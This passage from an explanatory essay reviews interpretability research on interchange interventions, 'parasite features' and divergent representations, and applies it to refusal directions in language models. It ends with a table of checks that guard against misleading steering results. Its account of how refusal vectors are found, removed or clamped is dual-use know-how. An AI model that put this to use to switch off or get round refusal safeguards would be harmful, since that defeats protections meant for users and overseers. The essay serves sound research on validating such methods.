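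A rotation can't amplify the gap between the groups. If the two directions are perpendicular and the groups don't differ along the second one, a rotation can turn a gap of 2 into a shift of only about 1, as in the opening example. The theorem for rotations therefore requires a much wider gap.

Sutter and colleagues first tried a variable that no competent language model should have. They paired masculine subjects with singular verbs and feminine subjects with plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, because it added a linear change to two coordinates. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on new sentences in Pythia-1B.

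Plain rotations worked less consistently in that model, but in GPT-2 Medium the best rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12.5 on average, slightly more than the best flexible map did. This result is more worrying for work on refusal, because a swap along one trained direction is a rotation.

The second experiment tested a variable that researchers had taken seriously. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether it needs to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from the sum of 18 and 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work using rotations had not found this variable, but the more flexible map found something that behaved just like it.

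It was probably a parasite. The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any other number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy, and no sensible method of addition would use such a variable. Erasing the two-dimensional subspace also had little effect on addition, lowering accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while erasing random subspaces left it at 99.12 percent on average. This is weaker evidence by itself, because a redundant variable or self-repair could also keep accuracy high. Llama may still represent the carry in some nonlinear way.

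To see how the maps worked, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the model's output at each. They call the resulting pictures intervention landscapes. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. For the parasites, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. Both groups lay in an area where the output did not change.

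In a further experiment, they made the model label a sentence positive or negative according to whether it was about food or entertainment, even though its adjectives made the sentiment clear. The swap made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other one, on sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new. Testing on new words therefore did not reveal that this swap was misleading, although it did reveal the problem with the nonlinear maps of 2025.

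Parasite features are also harder to avoid than the illusion in GPT-2's MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for variables in the residual stream, but Sutter and colleagues found parasite features there. Each of the two directions can have a role in some other computation, so neither has to be disconnected or dormant.

### When an unnatural state matters

Swaps often create activations that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these divergent representations and gives a geometric reason for them. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape other than a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

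They also measured divergence in real models and found that edits with mean differences, SAE reconstructions, and swaps with trained alignment maps all moved activations away from their natural distribution. If divergence alone invalidated a result, nearly all causal interpretability research would be invalid.

Some divergence is harmless. The unusual part of the activation may not affect later layers, or those layers may respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, so changing it from 3 to 1 makes no difference. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect a layer's output can still mislead someone studying the separate steps inside that layer.

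Harmful divergence activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after an edit. Their toy example has two classes, which can stand for refusing and answering. Harmful requests give the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and harmless ones give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the network's three hidden units computes

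$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This unit's activation is 0 for all four requests. Adding the mean difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first harmless request raises it to 0.5, while the other two units remain at 0. The network then refuses, but only because of a unit that no natural request activates. A difference-in-means vector can therefore have the expected effect through the wrong mechanism, even at its natural length.

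An interchange intervention avoids the problem in this network. The first harmless request already has a higher projection than the average harmless request, so adding the full mean difference raises its projection to 1.5 times the harmful one. Copying the harmful projection adds only two thirds of that difference. The hidden unit then stays at 0, and the network still answers the request.

Divergence can also have effects that do not appear in a test set. Grant and colleagues extended the toy network so that the same edit gives the intended output in some contexts and an unrelated third output in others. Similarly, an edit that seems to change only refusal on short test prompts could have other effects in a long conversation.

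A partial remedy is to penalise an alignment map during training when its swaps produce activations far from natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced this divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In small artificial tasks, maps with less divergence also transferred better to new classes. The penalty doesn't guarantee that a swap uses a natural pathway. It also may not detect parasites, because their steering directions can be active on ordinary inputs, so the edited activation may be close to a natural one.

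### Which refusal vectors are most exposed

None of these five papers tested refusal, so applying their results to it is an inference.

The risk of a misleading result is probably highest for vectors trained to change refusal. Examples include the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, two of the three vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared, and the direction that Li and Kasneci learned to remove. Training rewards an effect on refusal whether or not the model ordinarily uses the pathway that produces it. The resulting vector can therefore combine a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests with an unrelated one that triggers refusals.

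A difference-in-means vector is partly protected from this problem, because a dormant coordinate has the same value in both groups and so contributes nothing to their difference. In the opening example, the mean difference is (2, 0, 1), which is zero in the dormant second coordinate. Arditi and colleagues selected vectors by their effect on refusal, but only from a limited set of mean differences, so they were much less likely to pick a misleading vector by accident than if they had searched over all directions.

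This protection doesn't extend to poorly matched prompts. Suppose the first coordinate in that example actually represents chemistry, and all of the harmful requests happened to be about chemistry. A harmless chemistry question then gives (2, 0, 0), and a harmless cooking question gives (0, 0, 0). Copying the mean-difference direction's value from the first into the second gives

$$h' = 0.8 \times (2, 0, 1) = (1.6,\; 0,\; 0.8)$$

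The third coordinate is now above 0.5, so the model refuses, although neither question was harmful. The swap has made a difference in topic cause a refusal, much as a parasite feature would.

SAE features have a different weakness because a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can differ, which gives a swap the same form as the linear map above. An SAE's training doesn't reward control over refusal, so an accidental link is less likely than with a trained map. But picking the most steerable of tens of thousands of features restores some of that risk. Sutter and colleagues speculate in *Parasite Features* that an SAE could merge a separating direction and a steering direction into one feature.

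Clamping can also be incomplete. Cui and colleagues (2026) report that behaviour suppressed by clamping SAE features can return while the features stay clamped.

### Checks on a successful swap

The checks below follow from these results. None is conclusive, and they have different blind spots.

| Check | Warning sign | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Test kinds of harm that played no part in finding the direction. | The effect disappears. | Parasite features can work on new inputs. |
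| Swap between harmless requests on different topics. | The model starts to refuse. | It covers only the topics tested. |
| Copy the component's entire activation. | The direction has an effect, but the entire activation doesn't. | It is of little use in the residual stream. |
| Remove the part of the direction that later layers can't use. | Most of the effect disappears. | A direction the model really uses may also fail. |
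| Train the same kind of map for an absurd variable, or on a network with random weights. | It scores about as well. | It applies only to trained maps and vectors. |
| Vary two coordinates of the map separately. | Requests differ along one line, but refusal changes along another. | It needs a map with at least two coordinates. |
| Erase the direction and compare with random ones. | Refusal changes no more than with random directions. | Redundancy and self-repair can give the same result. |
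| Measure how far swapped activations are from natural ones. | They are much further away than natural activations are from each other. | Some divergence is harmless, and some parasites stay close to natural activations. |

For a difference-in-means direction, the swap between harmless requests is probably the best test to start with, because it takes little work and targets the direction's main weakness. For a trained vector, the absurd variable is more informative. An experimenter could train a vector by the same method to make the model refuse requests about food and answer requests about films. If swaps along that vector work as well as swaps along the supposed harm vector, the harm vector could still be genuine, but its interchange score would be little evidence of that.
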